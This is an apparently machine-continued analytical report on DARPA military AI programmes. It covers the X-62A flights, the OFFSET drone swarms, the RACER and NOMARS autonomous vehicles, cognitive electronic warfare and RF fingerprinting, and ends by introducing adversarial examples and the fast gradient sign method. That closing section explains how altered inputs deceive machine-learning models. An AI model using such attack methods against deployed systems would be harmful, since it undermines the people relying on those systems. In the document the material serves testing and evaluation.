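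Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI" in the confusion of modern war. His successor, Patrick Highland, called the F-16 flights an early glimpse of how AI agents might change air warfare. DARPA says the programme will now improve the speed and "predictivity" of its model development and test several aircraft together in more complex situations. If "predictivity" means how well simulations predict flight results, AIR is still working on the kind of differences between simulation and flight that Hefron reported after the first X-62A flights.

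DARPA eventually wants human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft, and it expects AIR's results to help the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. If the software makes a mistake in a converted F-16, the safety pilot can flip a switch and take over within seconds. The drones will have no safety pilot aboard, so the same mistake could make the mission fail if the commander is busy or an enemy has jammed the radio link.

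## Field trials of swarms, ground vehicles and ships

Between 2017 and 2021, DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme put one person in charge of dozens of small robots, too many to watch individually the way a safety pilot watches one F-16. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) identifies the future users as small infantry units fighting in cities. DARPA wanted a swarm of 250 drones and ground vehicles that could work for four to six hours across about eight city blocks.

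Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, each built a complete swarm from small commercial robots. Raytheon BBN's robots cost between $750 and $3,900 each. The teams tested their swarms in mock towns where American troops practise urban combat. The last exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on a site about 300 metres across with about 45 buildings.

### Directing a swarm

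The commander of Raytheon BBN's swarm picks a tactic and a place, and software works out how the robots will carry it out. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Julie Adams, who worked on the system, compares the commander to a quarterback choosing a play. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes how the swarm inspects a building. A central program chooses the nearest free drones with suitable cameras, four for the walls and one for the roof. Each drone climbs to a random height between 25 and 50 metres, plans its own route, and descends close to the building to inspect it. It flies back when it has finished or when its battery runs low, usually after 10 to 20 minutes.

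In the towns, DARPA represented hazards and items of interest with AprilTags, which are printed square codes that a camera can easily read. A robot that detected a tag looked up the tag's number in a table to determine whether it stood for a civilian, a gunman or a bomb. Some tags had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "kill" a robot that got too close. The robot then had to stop its task until a "medic" revived it.

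### How many robots worked

Raytheon BBN's team meant to bring 250 robots to Fort Campbell but had only 183, of which 139 were drones. On 16 November, when important visitors came to watch, the team planned to launch 91 at once. It launched 74 of them (81%) in the first 35 minutes. The other 17 may include robots that worked but had no clear path, so at most 19% broke down before launch.

Crowding was a serious problem. DARPA had deliberately made the launch area small, and the team kept the robots five metres apart on the ground because their GPS positions could be wrong by up to that much. Drones blocked by other drones had to hover while they looked for a new route, which drained their batteries. Tags also "killed" many of the robots soon after they set off.

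The next day was worse, with gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, and the mobile network that connected the robots kept failing for the first hour and a half. After each network restart, the team had to restart every robot. Because the robots all depended on one network, a single fault could stop them together, even though a swarm is supposed to keep working when it loses a few members. Treating each robot's failures as independent would therefore greatly overestimate the swarm's reliability.

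Northrop Grumman's robots could relay messages to one another, which made them less dependent on any one radio mast. But Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that if the program that ran their swarm's tactics failed, nobody could command the robots.

Northrop Grumman brought 274 robots and, by the end of the event, had 174 working at the same time under one operator. Some of the other 100 were spares, so the dropout rate can't be calculated from these figures. In one run, a swarm of 100 robots found about 600 tags in roughly the first 20 minutes. The ground robots couldn't drive through doorways because of errors in their sensors and position estimates, so the team took part mainly in the opening reconnaissance phase of the mission and did little of the later work of isolating targets, raiding buildings and holding ground.

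### The commander's workload

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of Raytheon BBN's two commanders. The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. Software used these and other readings to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted 60 or more as overload.

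| Period | Estimates | Overload | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1% |
| 16 November, with visitors watching | 432 | 70 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, after most visitors left | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7% |

The commanders were overloaded for about 31 minutes out of 17 hours, and the longest unbroken spell lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. The low total is only partly reassuring, because the overload came in bursts, often when many robots needed attention, and a commander in a real battle can't choose when those bursts come.

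The highest reading came while the commander was checking which drones were stuck above the launch area and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been "killed". The longest spell came while the commander was working out how many robots were still active and how many needed new batteries. The display marked "killed" robots, and pointing at a robot brought up its battery level and current task. With dozens of robots moving, the commander probably still had to piece together the overall situation manually. A short explanation of why each group was returning might have reduced this work, but both commanders used the same interface, so the results can't show whether it would have.

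The estimates are rough. The virtual reality headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average value for visual workload, which one of the commanders considered the largest part of the job. The noise meter also malfunctioned in every session. On the visitors' day, the commander rated their stress at 7 out of 7 shortly before the start. This stress seems to have raised their heart rate enough that the software misclassified it as physical effort, so some of the 16.2% may reflect nervousness about performing in front of visitors.

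Both commanders had been helping to develop the system since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week, so they had much more practice than an infantry soldier would have. The 100 robots in the study's title include simulated ones. On the main days of measurement, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones. Simulated robots always carried out their orders, while real ones sometimes didn't, so 20 extra simulated drones probably gave the commander less trouble than 20 extra real ones would have. The largest real fleet, with 140 robots, took part in a session that the two commanders ran together.

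### How many robots per person

Taranta and colleagues cite a standard estimate of how many similar robots one operator can manage, called fan-out:

Fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT*

Here *NT*, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *IT*, the interaction time, is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. If each robot can work unattended for nine and a half minutes and new instructions take 30 seconds, the operator can manage 20 robots.

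An operator managing 174 robots in this way, even at five seconds each, would need every robot to operate unattended for more than 14 minutes, about as long as a small drone's battery lasts. Northrop Grumman's operator avoided this problem by commanding groups, and in one run sent out every available robot using nine tactics.

Group commands work well until robots fail in different ways. The operator then has to handle them one at a time, and the original formula applies again. Taranta and colleagues report that hardware errors and missing automation sometimes left the operator with no useful order to give, so robots sat idle. The trial showed that one person can direct 174 robots in what was mostly a search, but it gives little evidence that one person could direct them in an assault on a building, where robots would get stuck or lost more often and mistakes would matter more.

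The operator also had help. A separate commander decided what the swarm should do next, an engineer monitored its condition, and a field officer, eight or nine support staff and a network specialist kept it running. Including the operator, that makes 13 or 14 people, or about one for every 13 robots. Some of them were there because this was an experiment with safety rules, and an army might manage with fewer. But an army that planned its staffing around the ratio of 174 robots to one operator would soon have too few people to keep the batteries charged.

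### Driving off road, and counting interventions

Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), which DARPA began in 2021, developed software to drive ground vehicles across open country without GPS or a route mapped in advance. Small errors in position matter less there than in the doorways at Fort Campbell, but ditches, rocks and soft ground may not appear on any map. The software combines algorithms and neural networks, and DARPA meant it to work on any vehicle with suitable sensors.

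Daigle (2026), in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint*, reported in January that the programme was about to finish. In tests in late 2025, its vehicles crossed complex terrain "without human intervention". Field AI grew out of the research at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Overland AI out of the research at the University of Washington. Forming companies is one way of moving the research into use, and it suggests that investors see a market for the software, though it doesn't show how often the software fails.

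Daigle gives no speed, distance or number of runs for the final tests, so "no interventions" is hard to interpret. By the earlier calculation for clean flights, even 300 kilometres without an intervention would be compatible with a rate of one every 100 kilometres. A slow vehicle on easy ground would also need less help than a fast one among boulders.

Even a complete count measures the safety driver as well as the vehicle. Let *f* be the number of faults per 100 kilometres that would damage the vehicle if nobody acted, *c* the share of them that the driver catches in time, and *u* the number of times the driver takes over unnecessarily. Then

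Interventions per 100 km = *cf* + *u*

Suppose a vehicle has four faults every 100 kilometres that will cause damage unless the driver takes over. A nervous driver who catches 90% of them and takes over twice without need will record 5.6 interventions. A relaxed driver who catches half and never takes over without need will record 2. The vehicle looks almost three times better with the relaxed driver, although it suffers damage twice every 100 kilometres instead of 0.4 times. Testers should therefore publish accidents alongside interventions, and replay the recorded data to estimate what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

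The number of interventions also depends on how testers define one. If the vehicle stops whenever it cannot determine how to proceed and waits for a person to restart it, the safety driver may never need to take the wheel. An army would still want to count the restarts, because each one takes a soldier's time and leaves the vehicle standing in the open.

If testers define interventions carefully, counting them can help an army decide how many vehicles one soldier could supervise. At 20 kilometres per hour, a vehicle that needs help every 10 kilometres drives for half an hour between interventions. If each intervention takes two minutes, the fan-out formula gives (30 + 2) / 2, or 16 vehicles. The real number would be lower, since two vehicles will sometimes need help at the same time and one will have to wait.

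### A ship with nobody aboard

DARPA's No Manning Required Ship programme (NOMARS) built the USX-1 Defiant, a 55-metre vessel with no space for a crew. DARPA's *NOMARS* describes a ship meant to operate by itself for long periods, and the design goal is up to a year at sea without human intervention. Leaving out cabins and passageways makes the ship smaller and simpler, but nobody is aboard to tighten a leaking pipe. Greg Avicola, the programme's manager, has said that it is difficult to keep a ship reliable without people on board to maintain it.

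DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a log of the trials, reports that Defiant sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington State to southern California in five days in September 2025, averaging about nine knots. It then received water through a fuel connection with nobody aboard, docked under autonomous control and reached nearly 20 knots. By the end of the month it had covered another 1,000 miles. Engineers spent part of the winter modifying it to improve reliability, and in March 2026 its navigation and machinery software was in final acceptance trials.

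These voyages are much shorter than the design goal. If breakdowns serious enough to end a voyage occur at a constant average rate, the chance of avoiding one for a time *t* is e^(−*t*/*M*), where *M* is the average time between them. A ship that broke down every eight days on average would still complete a five-day voyage slightly more than half the time. To have a 90% chance of lasting a year, it would need to average about nine and a half years between breakdowns. Wear would make the requirement harder to meet, because parts such as pumps become more likely to fail over the year.

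Shipbuilders can partly make up for this with spare equipment. If each generator has a 90% chance of lasting the year, there is a 99% chance that at least one of two will last, provided they fail independently. Bad fuel or salt water in the engine room could stop both, much as the network failure stopped Raytheon BBN's robots. Engineers can also learn a lot by running pumps and generators ashore for thousands of hours, which is easier than reproducing a fight between two aircraft.

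DARPA's log includes distances and successful tests, but not the number of faults or of commands sent by people ashore. Both counts would be useful to the Navy office that is to take over the ship. Army Recognition identifies that office as PMS 406, which is responsible for unmanned maritime systems. The fault count matters because a mechanical problem such as a blocked filter can make a mission fail even if the ship avoids every collision.

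### Telling hostile people from civilians

In OFFSET, the table of tag numbers recorded whether a person was dangerous, so the robots never had to judge this themselves. DARPA took up that problem in Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), which was meant to have autonomous systems find hostile people in a city before American troops came into contact with them. The systems would combine several kinds of sensor with knowledge of human behaviour and "measurable human responses", and a person would make the final decision about how to react to a threat.

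Distinguishing hostile people from civilians is closer to a decision to use force than driving or navigation is. DARPA's *URSA* gives goals but no results. Anyone judging such a system would want to know at least how many hostile people it missed and how many civilians it flagged as hostile.

The false-alarm rate matters especially because most people in a city are not hostile. Suppose one person in 1,000 is hostile, and the system detects 95% of hostile people and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it would flag 95 of the 100 hostile people and 1,998 others. Fewer than one in 20 of the people flagged would be hostile, even though the system would classify 98% of all the people correctly.

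A soldier who sees only the machine's video may be unable to correct these mistakes. An explanation such as "this man turned back when he saw the patrol" would at least let the soldier consider innocent reasons for turning back. But it could make a weak alert more convincing, as in the experiments where explanations led people to accept more of an AI's wrong answers.

Researchers would also find it hard to test such a system realistically. They could hire actors to play attackers and civilians, but the system might then learn how actors behave when told to look suspicious. Real attackers try to look ordinary, and frightened civilians may run.

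### What preparation makes easier

The OFFSET teams knew a great deal about the town before they sent in their robots. The organizers gave Northrop Grumman's team the positions of kerbs, walls and power lines, and the team had modelled the buildings from floor plans and a site visit. Before each run, the team had about an hour to choose a plan and set out the robots. An infantry unit might get good maps of an enemy town but would be unlikely to get two weeks of practice there. Northrop Grumman could use a larger share of its robots with each run, partly because the team kept repairing and adjusting them for the same site.

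This information still had gaps. The team's digital map left out trees, so the operator had to draw no-go zones around them by hand. Trials are valuable for finding such problems, and the team would have missed this one at a better-prepared site.

DARPA also deliberately made the exercise harder by restricting the launch area and by announcing late in the exercise that both swarms would operate in the town at the same time. The teams had to work in cold buildings and strong wind. These conditions tested the swarms' robustness to some kinds of difficulty, but an opponent could have jammed their network or covered the tags. The tags followed fixed rules, which made the simulated enemy much more predictable than people would be.

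None of the trials tested whether explanations helped the people in charge. Adams and colleagues studied workload with a single interface, and Taranta and colleagues postponed a full user study in simulation until more tactics would be available. No such test appears in Daigle's article on RACER or DARPA's log for Defiant.

Researchers could use OFFSET's software to test fairly cheaply whether explanations help soldiers supervise a swarm, since Northrop Grumman's simpler simulator can handle more than 100 robots on one computer. They could recruit soldiers who had not helped to build the system, plant faults in some of the simulated robots, and tell half the soldiers why each group of robots had stopped or turned back. They could then compare how many faults each half of the soldiers caught and how many healthy robots they recalled by mistake.

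## Machine learning for electronic warfare

An enemy could use a jammer to cause the kind of network failure that stopped Raytheon BBN's swarm at Fort Campbell. DARPA has also funded machine learning to attack or protect radios and radars. Much less of the evidence about this research is public than for swarms or fighter jets, because an enemy who knew which signals defeat an American jammer would start using them.

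### Why libraries of known signals fall behind

In a hypothetical example, an aircraft's library of known signals lists a missile battery's radar as transmitting at 9.0 to 9.2 gigahertz, with 1,000 to 1,200 pulses a second. A signal within both ranges triggers the response analysts have stored for that radar. Aviation Today's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* compares this matching software to a spreadsheet.

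Yiftach Eisenberg of DARPA told Defense News that this worked well while enemies needed years to develop a new radar or radio. A software-defined radar can change its signal without new hardware.

If the battery in the example moves to 9.4 gigahertz, its signal may match nothing in the library, which leaves the aircraft without a stored response. Or it may match the entry for a different radar, and the aircraft will apply the wrong response with no warning of the error. John Tranquilli, an engineer at BAE Systems, describes both failures in Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare* (2017). Analysts can't solve the problem just by widening the ranges, because an entry that covered 8.5 to 9.7 gigahertz would also match the navigation radars of ordinary ships.

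Tranquilli distinguishes unknown radars from adaptive ones. An unknown radar is missing from the library, perhaps because it is new or its operators are using a setting for the first time. An adaptive radar senses its surroundings and can design a new signal for every transmission, so even a good recording of its earlier signals may be of little help.

### The learning loop

A cognitive system uses a repeating cycle instead of a lookup. It senses the signals around it, works out what kind of device is sending each one and whether it is a threat, chooses a response, and checks whether the response worked. It then uses the result to choose its next response.

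Josh Niedzwiecki of BAE Systems gave Defense News the example of a jammer attacking an aircraft's communications. The system measures the power, frequency and bandwidth of the jamming and chooses a protection based on past experience. If the aircraft's radios then work properly, the system records a success.

Judging the result is fairly easy here because the radios belong to the aircraft. It is much harder when the aircraft is doing the jamming, because the system has no access to the enemy's radar screen or radio headset and can only detect changes in what the enemy transmits.

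Engineers also have little data to train such a system on. Chris Rappa, another BAE Systems engineer, told Aviation Today that developers of driverless cars can collect limitless data, but nobody has a large store of signals from unknown radars. Existing recordings are often poor, old and unlabelled. Developers therefore rely heavily on simulation, in which radars behave only in ways that someone thought to program.

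### BLADE and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures

BLADE, the DARPA programme for jamming wireless communications, ended with flight tests in 2016. Lockheed Martin wrote the learning software, and Raytheon supplied the electronic warfare equipment that ran it. Engineers from both companies flew for several hours in a modified Piper Navajo, a small twin-engined aircraft, at a government test site and collected signals from military radios, mobile phones and specialised data links. According to RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016), a reprint of Lockheed Martin's announcement, more than 25 people from several government organisations watched the system detect, characterise and jam signals that changed to avoid it.

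Paul Tilghman, who managed the programme, said that DARPA had given the system almost no information about the target radios beforehand. The test therefore required the system to learn the signals rather than look them up. The testers still chose the radios, so the signals were unfamiliar only to the software.

Lockheed Martin claimed that BLADE countered new threats "in minutes, not months". Engineers usually take months to study a signal and devise a countermeasure in a laboratory. The claim may be right, but it doesn't show how often the countermeasures worked. Tilghman called the test a success but would not give Defense News the success rate or name the service that would take over the technology. Even if the system had faced ten unfamiliar signals and countered them all, the calculation for test flights without failures would still allow a failure rate of up to 26%.

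Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), the companion programme for radars, aimed to produce countermeasures in real time. A few minutes may be fast enough against a radio network that operates all day, but an aircraft with a missile on the way may have only one minute. ARC's software also had to pick out an unknown radar among hostile, friendly and neutral signals.

DARPA paid two teams to attempt this. BAE Systems' contracts totaled $35.5 million, according to Monch's *DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project*. Leidos led the other team and gave Exelis a subcontract worth up to $15.6 million to run Leidos software on its electronic warfare hardware, as ASDNews' *Exelis, Leidos Continue Work to Counter Future Radar Threats* (2015) reported.

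BAE Systems says that in the second phase it countered advanced threats in a "closed-loop test environment", but it gave no numbers. In such a test, the radar and the jammer react to each other, which is more demanding than playing back a recording. For the third phase, the company planned to test the software against advanced American radars and work towards fitting it to modern combat aircraft. American radars are convenient stand-ins for foreign ones, which may react differently.

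Tilghman also planned a flight demonstration for 2018, in which ARC would face radars that were not in its "playbook". DARPA states the programme's aims in its summary but gives no results.

Despite the secrecy, officials with the right clearance could have seen the success rates, and the BLADE test signals were "instrumented", so the testers could presumably measure which messages got through. But outside researchers can't look for flaws in a test they aren't allowed to read about. The public evidence that either system works comes almost entirely from the companies that built it and the agency that paid for it.

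Joe Ottaviano of Lockheed Martin, describing a Navy system for ships, said that testing was becoming harder than development. He said the biggest challenge at the time was defining success against highly adaptive threats.

### When the jammer learns the wrong lesson

In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, Tilghman argues that electronic warfare is a good place to develop military AI because mistakes do little harm. He says the systems don't control lethal weapons and can correct a bad decision almost immediately. That is reasonable for a jammer that briefly fails to block a phone call, but much less so for one protecting an aircraft from a missile. In either case, the system has to detect a mistake before it can correct it.

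In an invented example, a jammer starts with a 50% estimate that its response to an enemy radio works. It then looks for a visible sign of success, such as the radio going quiet. The sign appears 80% of the time when the jamming works. It also appears 30% of the time when the jamming fails, because radio operators sometimes stop talking anyway. By Bayes' rule, one sign raises the estimate to

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.73

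A second sign raises the estimate to 88% if the two signs are independent. If the radio is quiet both times because its operator is at lunch, the second silence adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 73%.

An enemy could fake the sign by having its operators go quiet 95% of the time when the jamming fails and send their messages another way. A jammer that still assumed 30% would make a less accurate estimate after each silence. The table shows the effect of several silences in a row, and the estimate a more cautious system would make if it allowed a one-in-five chance that the enemy was faking.

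| Signs in a row | Estimate that ignores faking | True chance that the jamming works, if the enemy fakes | Estimate that allows for faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 46% | 65% |
| 2 | 88% | 41% | 72% |
| 3 | 95% | 37% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 33% | 71% |

After four signs, the first system assigns a 98% probability to the success of a response that has only a one-in-three chance of working. The cautious system's estimate never rises above 73%, however many signs it receives, and eventually falls because a fake that appears 95% of the time is more regular than a genuine one.

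The error can also outlast the mission, because a jammer that saves its 98% estimate will start the next flight by choosing the same response. If the enemy then stops faking the sign and it no longer appears, the jammer's estimate will drop below 50% only after the sign has been absent four times in a row.

Caution prevents overconfidence, but to tell whether its jamming worked, the system needs signs that are hard to fake. Tranquilli says that BAE Systems infers the effect of its techniques from what a radar physically has to do to accomplish its task. If a radar must keep its beam on an aircraft to guide a missile, an enemy who turns the beam away to pretend to lose the aircraft really does lose it, unless another sensor takes over. An engineer can use this reasoning before a mission to rank signs by how hard they are to fake. The public accounts don't show how well BLADE or ARC judged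 whether jamming had worked, or whether anyone in the tests tried to deceive them.

### A contest with countable results

DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge avoided the feedback problem because every radio was part of the contest and the organisers could count the data that got through. The challenge ran from 2016 to 2019 and was about sharing the radio spectrum rather than jamming it. Governments normally divide the spectrum into fixed bands and license each one to particular users, so some bands sit idle while others are overcrowded. DARPA asked for radios that would coordinate with each other, from moment to moment, which frequencies each should use.

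APL, the laboratory that ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, built the test facility, called the Colosseum. *Overview of the Colosseum* (Coleman, McKeever and colleagues, 2019) describes a server room filled with 128 two-channel radios, which transmitted into a large emulator instead of the air. The emulator could calculate how distance, movement and buildings would alter the signal for each of the 65,536 pairings of the 256 channels. DARPA released more than 100 scenarios, from a shopping plaza full of Wi-Fi hot spots to a battlefield with jammers.

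The scoring required each team to deliver its own traffic, such as video and email, with limited delay while keeping the other teams above a minimum level of service. *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), written by one of the competitors, points out that no team could win simply by being greedy.

The most informative test came in December 2018. Each of the eight remaining teams repeated an earlier scenario with its radios' intelligent software on and off, and had to score higher with it on. Few DARPA programmes have compared a system so directly with a version of itself without the AI. The comparison still depended on how well the radios performed with the software off, and a team that built its own ordinary mode had no reason to make it perform well.

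Ten teams reached the final in Los Angeles in October 2019. DARPA (2019) announced that GatorWings, from the University of Florida, had won the $2 million first prize by a single point. According to RCR Wireless' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*, the team had finished fifth and sixth in the preliminary tournaments and narrowly escaped elimination twice during the final. Different scenarios might easily have produced a different winner. DARPA describes GatorWings' reinforcement learning as one step beyond a basic system of rules.

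For DARPA, the main result was that several teams' radios used the spectrum better than fixed allocation does. RCR Wireless reports that they fitted in 3.5 times as many signals and outperformed LTE, the standard behind 4G phones, but doesn't explain how this was measured. Users also want more than total capacity. A fixed band wastes spectrum, but its owner can expect it to be free in an emergency. Radios that share spectrum could carry 3.5 times as much traffic overall and still drop an urgent call, so a military user would need to know how the worst-served radio performed.

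The teams also had some help that would be unavailable in war. Their radios exchanged information about their spectrum use over a wired link, which no enemy would join, and the emulated jammers transmitted noise without analyzing their targets' behavior. *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) examines a harder case, in which several learning radars share spectrum without communicating. In tests with one radar at a time, the method it proposes consistently earned among the highest rewards, though not always the highest. Two standard learning methods came first only under particular spectrum conditions. Consistency is probably more useful to a military than an occasional best result, since nobody can choose the conditions in advance.

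### Recognising a transmitter by its flaws

*Radio fingerprinting* is the attempt to recognise a transmitter by small faults in its circuits. Its amplifier, for example, might distort strong signals slightly more than the next one off the production line. A radio can send a false name, but these faults are harder to hide. *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* (Hiles and Ahmad, 2025) lists signals intelligence and electronic surveillance among the uses of radio fingerprinting.

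In August 2017, DARPA launched Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems (RFMLS), a program that included fingerprinting (DARPA, 2017). Participants included Northeastern University and BAE Systems, which announced its $9.2 million contract in *DARPA contract to apply machine learning to the radio frequency spectrum* (2018). In a smaller study before the program, a neural network had identified how signals carried their information, for example by AM or FM. Tilghman said it beat traditional methods at every level of noise.

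Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues on the Northeastern team published unusually detailed results on a 400-gigabyte DARPA dataset in *Exposing the Fingerprint*. They trained networks on recordings of about 5,000 Wi-Fi devices and 5,000 aircraft transponders, which broadcast an aircraft's position. The best network identified 92% of transmissions when choosing among 50 transponders and 77% when choosing among 5,000. Accuracy was lower for Wi-Fi, at 64% for 50 devices and 26% for 5,000. A random guess among 5,000 devices would be right 0.02% of the time.

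Radio signals bounce off walls, vehicles and people on their way to the receiver, and the copies arrive at slightly different times and add together. Engineers call the path's combined effect on the signal the *channel*. Receivers can partly undo this effect through equalisation, which compares a known part of the signal with what arrived. The team tested whether its networks could still recognise Wi-Fi devices on a different day, when the channel had changed. These are the results for the larger of its two networks.

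| Training and testing | Devices | Accuracy without equalisation | Accuracy with equalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 100 | 75% | 54% |
| A mix of days for both | 100 | 81% | 74% |
| One day for training, another for testing | 50 | 1% | 26% |

Without equalisation, the network did no better on a new day than random guessing among the 50 devices, even though the cross-day test should have been easier with half as many devices to tell apart. Mixing days helped, but the test transmissions came from the same mix of days as the training data, so the network could still have recognised the channels.

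To find the cause, Al-Shawabka and colleagues recorded 20 radios with identical circuitry over several days. When each radio had its own antenna, accuracy was close to 100% on the day of training and about 5%, no better than chance, on any other day. The network had learned to recognize each radio's location rather than its hardware. When every radio sent its signal through the same cable, accuracy was 87% on the training day and 30% on another day. The channel can't fully explain that drop, because the cable hardly changed. Temperature and voltage may also alter the faults in the radios' hardware.

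Cekic, Gopalakrishnan and Madhow (2020), in *Wireless Fingerprinting via Deep Learning*, isolated the effect of the channel. They took clean recordings of 19 Wi-Fi devices and added a different simulated channel for each device and "day". Accuracy was 98% on the day used for training and 5.8% on a different day.

The researchers then tried to prevent the network from using the channel to identify devices. They made many copies of each training signal and passed them through random simulated channels, using the same set of channels for every device. In testing, they averaged the network's outputs over 100 similarly altered copies of each signal. Accuracy on a new day rose to 97.7% with training data from ten days and reached 47.8% with data from only one day.

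An army may have recorded an enemy transmitter only once, so the one-day result is probably closer to what it could expect. A real radio's frequency also drifts. When Cekic and colleagues varied both frequency and channel, they needed 20 days of data to reach about 90%, and without the altered copies the network was no better than guessing.

The researchers also trained a network only on the largest frequency shifts that the Wi-Fi standard allows. It recognised 99% of signals with those shifts but only 3% of signals with no shift. A tester who checks only the worst case could therefore miss a failure in ordinary conditions. Training on the whole range of shifts raised accuracy above 90% throughout.

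Noise had a similar effect on recordings of aircraft transponders. A network that Al-Shawabka and colleagues trained on strong signals identified only 16% of weak ones, while one trained on weak signals identified 93% of medium-strength ones. Training on noisy recordings, which are mostly what intelligence services have, may work better than training on clean ones.

Later work still reports high scores. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *SMoRFFI*, collected signals from 123 Wi-Fi devices of the same model and identified 89% with a random forest, a method that takes a vote among many decision trees. Given the earlier experiments, the first question about any such figure is whether the training and test signals came from different days and places. All these scores also come from choosing among known devices. A military receiver will often pick up signals from transmitters that no one has recorded,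 and a network that must choose from its list of known devices will misidentify them.

Cao, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) note in *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* that researchers have concentrated on changes of time and place and have explored deliberate deception less. In *Accelerating RF Autonomy for Uncertain Environments*, Davies (2022), a DARPA manager, credited RFMLS with finding more distinctive features in signals and speeding up detector development, but added that training on labelled examples works less well where conditions are highly uncertain.

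DARPA's contract terms prevented the Northeastern team from releasing the 400 gigabytes, so the team published more than seven terabytes of its own recordings, which other researchers can use to check the main finding. This openness makes RFMLS look worse than BLADE, whose failures are secret, but it gives commanders much better evidence about what to expect.

### Explanations before, during and after a mission

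Fingerprinting is a good test of explanations because the fault was serious and ordinary test scores had hidden it. In *Learning RF signatures with complex CNNs*, a talk on work partly funded by RFMLS, Madhow (2020) warns that neural networks "cheat whenever they can". He lists three shortcuts: recognising the channel, the frequency or the identity number that a device sends in its message.

A heat map could reveal that the network was relying on the identity number, because the number occupies a particular part of the transmission that the map would highlight. The channel and the frequency affect the whole signal, so a map of the most important moments might look sensible even if the network relied on one of them. The waveform is also a long string of similar-looking numbers, so an engineer can't judge the highlighted parts at a glance, as he could if the map highlighted the wheels of a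 truck.

Changing one property at a time works better, and Cekic and colleagues traced the fault to the channel and the frequency this way. Charles River Analytics did much the same with its Amidar agent. Engineers can run these tests before a mission, when they have hours to spare, and give the crew a usable explanation, such as "this system recognises radios by their location, so don't trust it after they move".

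During a mission, a pilot rarely has time to read an explanation. In the three seconds it takes to read a sentence, a radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second will have sent 3,000, and an adaptive radar may have changed its signal many times. Dan Kilfoyle of Raytheon expects pilots to find machine-learning electronic warfare systems hard to trust because they give instructions without reasons, and he suggested a knob for turning the level of "cognition" up or down. This would let the pilot limit the system without having to follow its reasoning.

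Even a quick explanation would be hard to act on, because a pilot can't see radio waves and has little basis for judging the system's choice himself. If the system chooses the right response 90% of the time and the pilot, working alone, would do so 20% of the time, the formula for team accuracy shows that he improves on the system only if he rejects its wrong choices more than 36 times as often as its right ones, which few explanations could enable him to do.

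The engineers who build these systems disagree about the role of people in them. Rappa wants to take humans out of the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, so that American systems can react faster than their opponents. Tilghman thinks full autonomy is acceptable "within the right constrained profile". John Thompson of Northrop Grumman, whose company was developing learning software for the Navy's EA-18G jamming aircraft, expects people to keep approving electronic attacks, either at the time or in advance. At these speeds, approval will mostly have to come in advance. The officer who gives it will need to know the system's limits, so explanations will be more useful during planning than in flight.

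Some brief messages might still help in flight if they concern a decision the pilot can make. For example, a pilot warned that the nearest radar resembles nothing in the training data might fly around it, although the warning wouldn't help him choose a jamming technique.

After landing, engineers can read the log to see what data the system had in memory and what state it was in when it acted. Rappa expects this to be the main way of understanding a system that learns in real time. In the invented jamming example, the log would show that the 98% estimate was based on four silences. An analyst could compare the times of those silences with recordings from other receivers and might find that the enemy had moved to another frequency. The analyst would have to check this before the Air Force shared what the jammer had learned with its other aircraft, or every jammer in the fleet would repeat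 the same mistake.

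## Testing military AI by attacking it

An enemy can mislead a jammer by going silent, which changes what the jammer's software observes. Opponents can also manipulate what many other systems that learn from data observe, and DARPA dates early demonstrations of this to 2014. To find out how a military system would cope, testers have to attack it themselves, because ordinary test data isn't chosen to make the system fail.

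### Three ways to deceive a model

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. In early ones, researchers changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. These changes can fool a model because their effects add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and sums the results, and the weights are all the same size, *m*, but some are positive and some negative. If random noise moves each pixel up or down by *ε*, most of the effects cancel out and the total typically shifts by about 100*εm*. An attacker who knows the weights can instead raise the pixels with positive weights and lower the others by the same *ε*, so that nothing cancels and the total shifts by 10,000*εm*, a hundred times as much.

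Neural networks are more complicated, but for very small changes they behave roughly like this simple model. The *fast gradient sign method* attacks them in one step:

altered image = original image + *ε* × sign(slope)

The slope for each pixel is how quickly the model's error grows as that pixel gets brighter.

A high average score on ordinary images is poor evidence of how well a model will perform against an opponent. The score is an upper limit, since the opponent can always leave the images unchanged, but accuracy under attack could be anywhere below it. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) goes further, arguing that tests under normal conditions provide no evidence about behaviour under attack.

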